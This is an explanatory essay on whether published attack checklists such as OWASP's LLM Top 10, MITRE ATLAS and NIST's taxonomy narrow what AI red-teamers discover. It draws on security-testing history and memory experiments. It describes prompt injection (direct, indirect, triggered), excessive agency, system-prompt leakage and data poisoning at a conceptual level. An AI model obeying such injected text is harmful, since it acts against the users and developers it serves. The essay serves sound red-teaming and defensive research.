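# Whether attack checklists narrow what AI red-teamers discover

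## What attack checklists are and what narrowing would mean

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that the people responsible for it can fix its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the adversary to help planners anticipate Soviet threats. The practice spread to computer security and airport security, and then to large language models (LLMs). These are the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and they produce text by predicting the next word. An AI red-teamer might try to get a chatbot to reveal another customer's data or take an unauthorised action. Penetration testing, an older, related practice, is an authorised attack on a computer system to find exploitable weaknesses.

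Many AI red-teamers now work from published lists of attacks and harms. A checklist is a fixed list of items that a tester has to cover. The items often come from a taxonomy, or classification, of attacks, weaknesses or harms. Lists remind testers of what they might forget and let a second team run the same test. The worry is that a tester who works down a list of known problems will mostly confirm those.

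Narrowing would matter because testers can't try every possible prompt. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens when documents are attached. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Many systems also generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless response on the first try may get a harmful one on the tenth.

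Verma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the models' generality. Developers can predict that a better model will guess the next word more accurately, but not which abilities and outputs will come with that. There is also no complete definition of failure to test against, since an invented detail that helps a novelist may ruin a legal brief. The fault may also lie in the software around the model, such as search functions or connected tools. Every red team therefore tests only a sample of possible cases, and the dispute over checklists is about what should guide the sampling.

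Testing is broadly either scripted or open-ended. In scripted testing, testers carry out test cases written in advance. In open-ended testing, also called exploratory testing, they choose each step based on what the last one showed. Verma and colleagues liken ordinary evaluation to rerunning existing software tests, and red-teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them. On that view, a checklist is an odd tool for a red team, because somebody has already discovered most of what is on it. In practice, the distinction is less clear. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that standard evaluation tools alone can hardly confirm that a system's defences are adequate, yet its own procedure has testers write risk scenarios and then attack scenarios before they begin attacking.

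### Three lists in force in late 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The current edition is dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranks first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. It means that an application gives the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs, so a mistaken or manipulated output turns into a damaging action. Each entry includes attack scenarios and suggested defences.

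ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is much longer and is arranged by the stages of an attack. Its top level lists tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting initial access or stealing data. Under each tactic are techniques for achieving it. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics. Its technique "LLM Prompt Injection" has three subtypes: direct, where the attacker is the user; indirect, where the hostile text reaches the model through a web page or another data source; and triggered, where a user's action or a system event sets off the injection.

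MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as the grade for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users set priorities by grade. The grade can mislead, however. Deepfake-assisted phishing, which MITRE added in April 2026, is graded "Feasible" although its description cites reported frauds against real companies. A tester who filtered out that grade would skip an attack that criminals apparently already use.

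The third list is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST planned to update it every year, but the March 2025 edition still appears to be the current one. The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, and covers attacks at every stage from training to deployment (HSToday, *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*). Two of its classes are evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. Its stated purpose is to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides.

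OWASP's document ranks priorities, MITRE's catalogues what attackers do, and NIST's standardizes vocabulary. None of them started out as a test plan. They become checklists when a manager, a contract or a piece of software requires testers to cover every entry.

Whether a finding counts as "on the list" also depends on the date. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added system prompt leakage, the exposure of a developer's standing instructions to the model. The 2026 edition widened that entry into "hidden context exposure", which also covers other material that the user was not meant to see. A tester who extracted a developer's instructions in 2024 had found something with no entry of its own, but the same finding a year later had one.

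The breadth of a checklist's categories matters as much as its edition. MITRE added triggered prompt injection as a separate item only in November 2025. A tester who came across one a month earlier could have filed it under the broad parent entry, where it would not have looked new. A count of discoveries outside a list means very little unless the researcher first fixes both the edition and the level of detail.

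### Four uses of a list

A list can serve as a script, with each item turned into a test case that a person or a program runs. Cunningham and Dotter describe early work of this sort at MITRE, which coded prompt injection attacks against an organisation's chatbot as playbooks for an automation tool so that users could swap in different models. A fixed script has no step for following up an unexpected result. How much it restricts the whole search depends on how much of the available time it takes and whether finishing it counts as finishing the test. If the scripted part takes one hour of forty, it may free the testers to explore.

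The same list can also serve as a prompt for ideas that testers are free to depart from. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, suggests using ATLAS to support threat modelling, the work of figuring out who might attack a system and how. It argues that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise", which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about lists. Used this way, a list doesn't forbid testers from looking elsewhere, so it could narrow their search only by influencing what they pay attention to. It could just as well broaden the search, because an unfamiliar entry may suggest an attack that isn't on the list.

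A manager can also use a list to divide the work. The assigned-focus method gives each tester a different class of fault and a procedure for finding it. This deliberately restricts each tester, but the team may search more widely because testers who would all have started with the same obvious attack now start with different ones. However, no one is assigned to look for failures outside the listed classes unless the manager asks someone to search without a set focus.

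Lastly, a list can be used to sort findings after testing ends, when it can no longer restrict the search. OWASP's latest edition is a large example. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. These incidents count for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counts for the rest.

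Sorting can still affect the next search. A hurried analyst may push an odd case under the nearest heading, and the next team then plans its work from the totals. According to Real Python, the 2026 edition reordered eight of the ten categories and kept all ten. Perhaps the ten headings really do cover the field. But sorting incidents into ten headings would produce the same result if an eleventh kind of failure were scattered among them, unless somebody kept a separate pile for cases that fit nowhere. (OWASP did publish a separate list for autonomous agents in December 2025, so new kinds of risk can also arrive as a new list.)

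### Narrowing, and what it is easily confused with

An unlisted finding is a real failure that fits no item on the list in use when the tester found it. Narrowing is a drop in unlisted findings caused by using a list, with testers and effort held equal. If a company gives its checklists to junior staff and the open-ended work to veterans, a raw comparison of the two groups measures their difference in experience. Because one group works without a list, researchers have to sort both groups' findings against the same edition of the checklist, preferably without knowing who found what.

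Much of the argument about checklists concerns outcomes other than narrowing, and these can improve while narrowing takes place. The number of findings may rise just because a list points testers to easy ones, or because they record ten variants of a single flaw. Severity, the harm that a failure could do, is separate from the number of findings because one grave discovery can outweigh twenty trivial ones, and an unlisted finding may be trivial. Category coverage is the share of a taxonomy's classes in which a team tested, or the share in which it found something. The two shares can differ considerably, and neither covers anything outside the taxonomy. Repeatability is the degree to which a second team using the same method gets the same results. Developers need it to compare this month's model with last month's.

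In an invented example, a bank has a chat assistant and a list of ten classes of security attack. Two equally skilled teams test the assistant for the same number of hours, one open-endedly and the other with the list. A second pair of teams later repeats the exercise.

| Outcome | Open-ended team | Team with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 18 | 24 |
| Severe findings | 5 | 5 |
| Classes tested, of 10 | 5 | 10 |
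| Classes with a finding, of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Unlisted findings | 6 | 2 |
| First team's findings that the second team repeats | 6 of 18 | 20 of 24 |

The team with the list found more, covered twice as many classes and produced results that another team could largely reproduce, but it made only a third as many unlisted findings. Suppose one of the failures it missed is that the assistant tends to steer customers away from complaints they are entitled to make. No item on the list leads to that failure, because it isn't a security attack. A manager who looked only at the first four rows would call the list a success, and might still be right to use it, depending on how much harm the missed failures do. This one comparison would not establish that the list narrows what teams discover, because a gap of four findings between two teams could be luck. To establish that, researchers would need to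 assign many teams to the two methods at random.

### Why a missed failure is hard to count

Unlike the bank in the example, which can see both columns, a real team usually sees only one. Nobody has a complete list of an AI model's failures, so nobody can calculate what share a test missed. A missed failure is discovered only if another method finds it or a later incident reveals it.

Comparing two teams' findings gives an estimate of how many failures exist, though it may be misleading. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation for failures multiplies the two teams' totals and divides by the number of findings they share. If two open-ended teams made 18 findings each and shared 6, the estimate is 18 × 18 ÷ 6 = 54 failures. Together they found 30 different ones, which would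 leave about 24. If two list teams made 24 findings each and shared 20, the estimate is 24 × 24 ÷ 20, or about 29. Together they found 28 different ones, which would leave only about one.

But both pairs tested the same assistant, and the open-ended pair alone found more failures than the list pair's estimate of the total. The estimation method assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. A shared list breaks both assumptions by sending the two teams to the same places, and their agreement then makes the search look complete. Repeatable results are useful for comparing models, but they are poor evidence that few failures remain to be found.

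Incident records have a different bias. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on raw incident counts, although practitioners voted it first. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that the risk is overrated. Invicti recounts the opposite result for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom of the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident record. Because misinformation already had a heading, its incidents could be counted together and compared with the vote, which is not possible for a failure that has no heading.

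## The dispute over lists and methods in computer security

People who test computer security have argued about lists of known flaws since the 1970s. Most of them argued from experience and never compared testers who had a list with testers who didn't, so their writing is weak evidence on whether lists narrow testing. But most of the arguments imply predictions about what testers will find, which researchers can check.

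### Two ways to look for flaws in the 1970s

In the early 1970s Clark Weissman, of the System Development Corporation, devised the flaw hypothesis method, in which testers reason from a system's design to the flaws it might contain. His chapter in the *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995) describes four stages. Testers first study the design documents and code, brainstorm attacks, write each suspected flaw on a sheet, and rank the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to check. Then they try to confirm or rule out the higher-ranked flaws, mostly by reading, because live tests are expensive. When they confirm a flaw, they ask what caused it and whether the same cause has produced other flaws. Finally they recommend repairs.

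The third stage, generalising, is supposed to turn one discovery into several. Weissman cites Richard Linde's 1975 account of a test on an IBM operating system. The testers traced a simple coding error to a macro, a piece of code that programmers reuse, and so found the same error in many places.

Weissman does give testers a list of ten "generators" of suspicions, starting with past flaws in similar systems. Most of the others point to places where flaws tend to arise, such as an unclear design, an undocumented assumption, or an interface that nobody was responsible for. A tester who examines a neglected interface may find a flaw that no catalogue contains, so such a list should narrow the search less than a list of known flaws.

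Weissman's method still leaves the problem of limited time. On a weakly protected system, he expected a team of four to write up about 1,000 suspected flaws in six months, check about 400 of them and confirm 50 to 100. About 600 would go unchecked, and which ones would depend on the team's ranking. If a team judges likelihood by resemblance to past flaws, it can narrow its own search without any published checklist. Weissman wanted "creative folks with bizarre ideas" on the team and accepted that a test is only as thorough as the people doing it, so results should vary a lot with the choice of testers. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) still teaches the method, and holds that the value of a penetration study lies in its documentation and conclusions, whether or not the attempted break-in succeeded.

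The Protection Analysis project, at the University of Southern California, started from flaws that people had already found. Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek (1975), in *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, collected security errors from five operating systems. They wanted to reduce each error to a pattern, a set of conditions that must all hold for the error to exist. In one case, a user could give a program the same name as a system module, and the computer would run the user's program with the system's privileges. The general pattern had three conditions:

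- One system procedure calls another to locate an item by its name.
- It matters that the item is the genuine one.
- Neither procedure checks that it is.

These conditions don't mention the original system, so an evaluator can look for them in a different one. The evaluator first extracts every place in the code where the relevant features occur, using a program if possible, and then checks each place against the conditions.

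Carlstedt and his co-authors thought there were fewer than 25 basic types of error, and that searching with a pattern was far more effective than a "blind search". They also said that people with no experience of such work could find errors when they had a pattern to follow. Bisbey knew of an error three instructions away from one that somebody had already corrected. In a first trial on parts of Multics, another operating system, searching with patterns turned up several previously unknown errors.

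That was a success, but Carlstedt and colleagues did not report having a second group search the same code without a pattern. The new errors were also instances of a type already in the collection. A pattern could lead searchers to find more errors of listed types but fewer of unlisted types, and the Multics trial couldn't have detected this.

The project's final report, Bisbey and Hollingworth's *Protection Analysis*, describes the aim as finding techniques that could be automated where possible. Two decades later, Weissman judged that such tools had disappointed. The patterns tended to be specific to one system, and developers had to rebuild the tools for each new machine and programming language. He thought the tools might do better once the industry settled on fewer operating systems.

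### What the early classifications could and couldn't find

The RISOS project (Research in Secured Operating Systems), at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, sorted flaws into classes instead of writing search patterns. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) proposed seven classes of operating-system flaw in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, including incomplete parameter validation, where the system fails to check what a program passes to it. They argued that systems from different manufacturers share the same kinds of error, so a classification would help people analyse new systems. They did not claim to describe the flaws completely.

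Two of their cases, both from the TENEX operating system, support opposite conclusions. In the first, a command for deleting files lacked the permission check that the usual delete command performed. Abbott and colleagues thought the flaw had probably gone unnoticed for so long because hardly anyone used the command. A tester instructed to check permissions on every command would have found the flaw, while one following hunches might never have tried that command.

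The second case involved passwords in TENEX, which compared a submitted password with the real one character by character. A user could work out from the behaviour of the computer's memory how far the comparison had got. This cut the number of guesses needed for a password of N characters from around 64ᴺ to around 64 × N, or from about 280 trillion to about 512 for eight characters. Abbott and his co-authors pointed out that even if someone had proved the password checker and the memory system correct separately, the two together would still have leaked the password. A tester who ticked off components one at a time would therefore have passed both.

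Weissman includes this kind of password flaw among those that testers found by generalising from flaws they had confirmed. If he's right, knowing about old flaws helped testers find a new one because they reasoned from those flaws instead of only looking for repeats.

Both TENEX flaws fit easily into the seven classes once they had been found. Abbott and his co-authors filed the first under inadequate authorization and the second under implied sharing of confidential data. Another class, "exploitable logic error", could cover a great many flaws. Classes this broad are useful for sorting findings, but knowing to look for exploitable logic errors doesn't show a tester where to start.

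The number of examples in each class is also a poor guide to how common each kind of flaw is. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, a later classification, draws its cases from published accounts and makes no strong claims about how real flaws are distributed, because the cases aren't a random sample. A team that divided its time according to these totals would spend the most time on the kinds of flaws people had most often chosen to publish.

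### Manuals and the fear of leaving something out

The flaw hypothesis method leaves out much of the practical detail of running a test, which later manuals filled in. *Vulnerability Analysis*, a set of slides for the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, names several of these manuals, including the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) and a guide from NIST. LIMSWiki's *Penetration test* lists all three among the standard frameworks. The NIST guide, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), is a recommendation.

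These manuals leave room for judgement. Herzog's *The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2003) provides six methodologies and a structure for rules of engagement, which set out what a tester may do, but it also includes "rules of thumb". Pierce, Warren and Corray, in *In Pursuit of a Standard Penetration Testing Methodology*, compared published methodologies and found that they converge on reconnaissance, attack and escape. Such a sequence sets the order of a tester's work but doesn't specify which flaws to suspect. It should stop testers from skipping reconnaissance, but there is little reason to expect it to change how many unlisted flaws they find.

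The case for method rests on an imbalance between attackers and testers. SC Media's *Standardizing penetration testing* notes that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, which makes the tester's task much harder. A tester who has nine ingenious ideas but forgets to try the default password has failed the client. If this is right, testers who follow a method should miss fewer ordinary flaws, and a second team should be able to repeat more of their work. The TENEX delete command is a good example of what a method might catch. The argument does not cover flaws that the method's author didn't think of.

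### McGraw's objections and the replies

In January 2009 MITRE and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published a list of the 25 most dangerous programming errors. They drew it from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of more than 700 types of error. Gary McGraw, whose company Cigital sold software-security services, responded with an InformIT column, *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don't Work* (2009). Several of his reasons concern managers, training and metrics, but others directly concern the discovery of flaws.

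McGraw's most important complaint for testers is that lists favour bugs in the code over flaws in the design. He estimated that the two are about equally common. A design flaw can be present even when every line of code does what its programmer intended, as in the TENEX password case. If McGraw is right, testers with a list may find more problems overall than equally skilled testers without one, but a smaller share of those problems will be design flaws.

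MITRE, which maintains the list, weakens part of this criticism in its reply, *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Questions & Answers* (2011), which explains that the list covers design, configuration and installation as well as coding. McGraw preferred simple taxonomies to flat lists and recommended one called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has seven top-level classes. According to MITRE, that taxonomy focuses on bugs that programmers introduce while coding. By McGraw's own standard, his preferred taxonomy therefore looks worse than the list he criticized. However, including design problems on a list doesn't guarantee that testers will spend time on them. Coding bugs are often easier to check, so testers could still favor them when using the list.

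His better argument for taxonomies was that lists mix general problems with specific ones. One popular list included both buffer overflows, a specific memory error, and failure to protect network traffic, which could cover dozens of mistakes. Checking for the first takes a definite amount of work, but it's hard to say when a tester has finished checking for the second. MITRE conceded that its flat list traded a little usability for broader coverage.

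McGraw also argued that lists of particular problems go out of date quickly as technology changes. If so, teams using older editions should miss more unlisted problems, which researchers could test by giving some teams an old edition and others the current one. MITRE responded with a supplementary page of weaknesses "On the Cusp" and a separate set of priorities for developers who had already dealt with the familiar problems. The supplement should help testers who read it, but testers whose contract requires the 25 have no particular reason to do so.

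McGraw wanted testers to work from security requirements and abuse cases instead of lists. A requirement states what the system must do or prevent, and an abuse case describes how somebody might misuse it. For the invented bank's chat assistant, a requirement to tell customers about their right to complain would lead testers to the failure that the list missed. This approach should find more failures specific to one system, but it may miss routine flaws that a generic list would have caught.

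Weissman distinguished penetration testing from tests of specified security features because a penetration tester looks for capabilities that nobody specified and that even the developers may not know about. Testing each requirement in turn may not reveal these capabilities. Abuse cases might reveal some, but only those their author can imagine.

McGraw's last objection was that ten items aren't enough and 25 aren't much better. But a longer list can make narrowing worse, because it leaves testers less time to look elsewhere. His suggestion that automated tools should handle the known bugs would partly solve this, provided testers keep the time this saves. His column is also less hostile to lists than its title, since he granted that they get programmers thinking about attacks and make code easier to audit.

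Steven Christey of MITRE soon asked, in a message to a secure-coding mailing list titled *BSIMM* (Christey, 2009), why McGraw's own model of good security practice included a "top N bugs list". McGraw replied that his model meant a list for one organisation, built from its own bugs, and that a generic list was unlikely to fit anybody. Christey said he had recently told an audience that the Top 25 was incomplete and not necessarily relevant to a given organisation's needs. By this point the two men mostly disagreed about where a list should come from.

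McGraw said many of the organisations' lists came from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Manico (2009), in *BSIMM*, objected that such a list shows only what one vendor's tools can find. This is probably the most important point in the exchange about narrowing. If a tool can't detect a certain flaw, the flaw never enters the company's list, testers don't look for it, and it still appears rare in the next year's data. A tailored list could therefore narrow a search more than a generic one, while looking better supported by evidence.

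Public data weren't much better. MITRE said it ranked the 2011 list by surveying 25 organisations because suitable statistics didn't exist. In its 2006 report on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, a quarter of the cases either lacked enough information or fitted none of 37 types. MITRE doesn't separate the two groups, so the share that fitted no type could be from almost nothing to 25 per cent. Security consultants may also find different problems from those in the public record, and their contracts often forbid disclosure.

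### Whether a list can be only a floor

A common reply to McGraw was that nobody should expect a list to do everything. One reader commenting on Schneier on Security (2009), the blog of the security writer Bruce Schneier, suggested adding the word "alone" to the end of McGraw's title. Another, who worked for a small company, had spent the week defending its site against three kinds of attack he had read about on Wikipedia or in the news. He thought lists might be insufficient "but they don't hurt".

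His week is decent anecdotal evidence that published lists help people who know little about security. But a list can hurt a team that gets no extra hours to cover it. So the truth of "a list is a floor" depends on how a manager allocates the work, and may vary between companies.

Kenneth van Wyk, who had contributed to the Top 25, was more concerned. He valued the list for raising awareness, but he had seen auditors use an earlier SANS list as a mere checklist. He worried about "negative validation", where someone checks a system for known bad things, finds none, and assumes it is safe. If he is right, teams with a list should stop searching sooner and be more confident that few flaws remain. Researchers could measure this by letting testers choose when to finish and asking how many flaws they think they missed.

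Some companies sell testing that goes beyond the checklist. IOActive, one of them, complains in *Pen Test Like a Red Teamer* (2025) that a conventional test often ends as soon as the tester confirms a weakness. IOActive keeps the standard checks as a baseline but wants testers to pursue a goal, such as reaching sensitive data, by linking several weaknesses. Linking weaknesses is an old idea. Weissman called it "beading" and described testers who combined individually harmless flaws into an attack that gave them control of a machine.

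IOActive illustrates the approach with a hypothetical attack and matches every stage to an entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. Each step in this example of creative testing was therefore already on a list, and only the combination was new. If the example is typical, goal-led testers should report more severe outcomes but not necessarily find more kinds of weakness. Measured comparisons of scripted and exploratory penetration testing are better evidence on this than a vendor's hypothetical.

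Creative testers miss things too. In a comment on *Science isn't about Checklists*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, John Kelsey wrote that three different skilled attackers will typically find three different attacks. That's an argument for using several independent testers, or the assigned-focus method, rather than relying on one talented person. His claim also implies that two skilled testers' findings will overlap very little, which is easy to check.

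### Claims about who counts as a professional

A fair trial could settle most of these predictions, but not the part of the dispute that concerns status. How much a tester found with or without a manual wouldn't change anyone's view of what a professional ought to be. In his foreword to Tiller's *The Ethical Hack*, Ed Skoudis, a vice-president at the security company Global Integrity, wrote that baseline practices help separate "the professionals from the charlatans". Pierce and colleagues hold that a methodology is important for keeping the security profession distinct from "wanton attacks". On the other side, the post on Shostack + Friends Blog frames the problem as checklists and bureaucracy against the skilled professional.

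Both sides have commercial interests. A consultancy that sells expert judgement has reason to dislike checklists, since a client who trusts a checklist may hire somebody cheaper. The organisation behind OSSTMM certifies testers, so it gains if employers think a standard method matters. These interests don't make either side wrong, but reports of experience from people with something to sell need outside confirmation.

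Some remarks about status contain a testable claim. The blog post quotes Chris Eng, a penetration tester, on a client who was furious at the suggestion that testing was partly an art. The client set up a rigid internal process, which Eng thought was inefficient and still depended on a couple of bright people. If he was right, the client should have found much less when those people were away.

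## How a list can direct attention

A tester who is free to depart from a list may still think differently after reading it. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1960s, using word lists, diagrams of car faults and simulated patients. Their experiments compared people who had a list with people who had a different one or none, a comparison that most arguments in computer security lack. But the participants weren't attacking anything, so the results apply only partly to red-teaming.

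### Causes missing from a diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree for a car that fails to start to study how the layout of such a diagram affects people's judgement. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the part of that work most relevant here.

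One group of 93 people saw a tree with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

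Students who noticed the missing branches should have moved their share to "other". Instead, the students assigned most of it to the branches they could see. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
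| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and his co-authors concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but their figures suggest a somewhat larger difference. The mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were tiny, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little. Experienced red-teamers are therefore probably less susceptible than novices, though not immune.

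These people were estimating proportions rather than looking for faults, so the result applies most directly to a manager with a list of eight classes who has to decide how many hours to leave for everything else. That manager will probably leave too few. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures overall to be less likely, so a short list might make a system seem safer before anyone has tested it.

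Psychologists have disagreed about why people neglect the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people judge by what comes to mind, and causes that aren't on the diagram don't come to mind easily.
- **Ambiguity:** some causes could go under several headings, so people count a missing cause under a branch that is still there.
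- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

The researchers varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible. Separately, they observed which causes people came up with and how people sorted them. Availability accounted for much of the bias, and ambiguous categories added to it. The researchers could trace none of the bias to the tree's credibility.

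Each explanation would call for a different remedy in a red team. If unlisted attacks don't come to mind, testers will try fewer of them, so the list narrows their testing. Ambiguity is more of a problem when findings are sorted afterwards. Credibility would be the easiest to address, with a note at the top of the checklist saying that it is incomplete, but such a note probably does little. Russo and Kolzow found no credibility effect, and the students in the original experiment had already read a similar note.

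### Reminders that help and reminders that hinder

Red-teamers have to remember attacks as well as judge which ones matter, and reminders can interfere with memory. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words, briefly do something else, and then try to recall the list. Some of them see part of the list again as a reminder. Those people usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminders, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing impairment.

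Slamecka first documented in 1968, in a series of six experiments, that reminders can impair recall. In the first experiment, people who received half the words as reminders remembered fewer of the other half than people who received none. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined 109 samples totalling 5,605 participants and found a medium-sized impairment. It didn't depend significantly on the number of reminders or on how long people had to recall the words.

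A red-teamer draws on knowledge built up over years, while the people in these experiments recalled words they had learned a few minutes earlier. Pepe and colleagues review mixed results for general knowledge. Reminders made it harder to name US states in one study but not in another, and in a third they helped with some subjects and hurt with others. A longer gap between learning and recall also weakened the impairment. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) describes an experiment in which reminders hurt recall after a few minutes but improved it after 48 hours. One proposed reason is that the reminders brought back the context in which people had learned the words. These findings give only weak grounds for expecting an experienced tester to forget attacks after reading a list.

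Lehmer and Bäuml also discuss three possible causes of the impairment. The reminders may keep coming to mind and block other words, the brain may suppress the competing words, or the reminders may disrupt people's own order for recalling things. Recall recovered once the researchers took the reminders away if people had formed strong links between the words while studying them, but not if they had formed few. An expert's knowledge of attacks is presumably well linked, so putting the checklist away for part of the test might be enough to restore recall. Testers could also write down their own ideas before they open it, which would take an hour at most. Both suggestions are inferences from experiments with word lists.

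Testers can face a similar influence even without a checklist. Lehmer and Bäuml compare part-list cueing with collaborative inhibition, in which people recalling things as a group remember less in total than the same number of people working separately. The leading explanation is that hearing other people's answers disrupts the way each person remembers. An open-ended red team that brainstorms aloud may therefore lose ideas too. If so, testers would do better to write their lists separately and combine them afterwards.

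Category names tend to help people recall the items on a list, whereas a random selection of the items tends to hinder recall of the rest. In a 1966 experiment by Tulving and Pearlstone (abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools), people learned 12, 24 or 48 words that belonged to named categories. Those who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than those who didn't. The names helped most when the list was long and each category contained only a few words. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words people failed to recall were still in memory but couldn't be retrieved without a cue.

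This is good evidence that lists remind testers of what they might forget. A tester who knows about data poisoning but doesn't think of it during a chatbot test may need only the heading to remember it. One example from each category usually helps recall as well, though several examples from the same category can undo some of the benefit. A short list of broad classes should therefore interfere less with a tester's memory than a long catalogue of specific attacks. McGraw preferred taxonomies to flat lists for other reasons, but the memory experiments also support that preference.

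Red-teamers also have to invent attacks, which is more like design than recall. In 1991 Jansson and Smith described "design fixation", the tendency of designers who have seen an example to reuse its features. Designers in their experiments reused even features that the instructions ruled out. Similarly, a tester who has seen a published attack could produce ten variations on it and no new idea. But variations can still be useful in red-teaming, since a small change to a known attack may defeat a defence that stopped the original.

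### When the right diagnosis isn't on the list

Medical diagnosis is the closest laboratory parallel, because a doctor searches for a cause that a list of candidates may omit. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin (*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 2021). Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, all played by the same actor. The student could order any of 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray, before making each diagnosis.

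The control group of 30 students gave only a final diagnosis. The researchers prompted another 31 to also write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The other 29 got the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. Each of the list's two versions included the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients. The researchers told these 29 students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

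| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Right diagnosis among those written down | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt only | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

A list that contained the answer had a large and statistically clear benefit, but it is uncertain whether a list without the answer did harm. Accuracy with such a list was 43 per cent, against 49 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and her co-authors estimated a drop of 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a drop of 15 to a gain of 9. They chose the number of students to detect a large effect, so the experiment could have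 missed a moderate one.

The prompt group is arguably a fairer comparison, since the students with a list had the same prompt. The gap is then 10 points, although with groups this small it could be chance. If the loss is real, it seems to have come mainly from students thinking of the right diagnosis but not choosing it. Those with the incomplete list wrote it down almost as often as the prompt group (66 per cent against 69 per cent) but chose it less often in the end. The equivalent in red-teaming would be a tester who suspects an unlisted failure but tests for a listed one instead.

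Students with a list were also more confident, by about 10 points after adjustment, even when the right diagnosis was missing from the list and they were no more accurate than the control group. This fits van Wyk's worry about false reassurance, although these students didn't stop early and took longer than anyone else.

Students with the incomplete list spent about 45 per cent longer on each patient than the control group did, so a test with fixed hours might show a larger loss than this experiment did.

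On the raw figures, the students would still have done better with a list than with the prompt alone if the list contained the right diagnosis in at least 31 per cent of cases. That calculation assumes every diagnosis is equally important. If the list left out the most dangerous diagnoses, it could do harm overall even if it contained the right one much more often.

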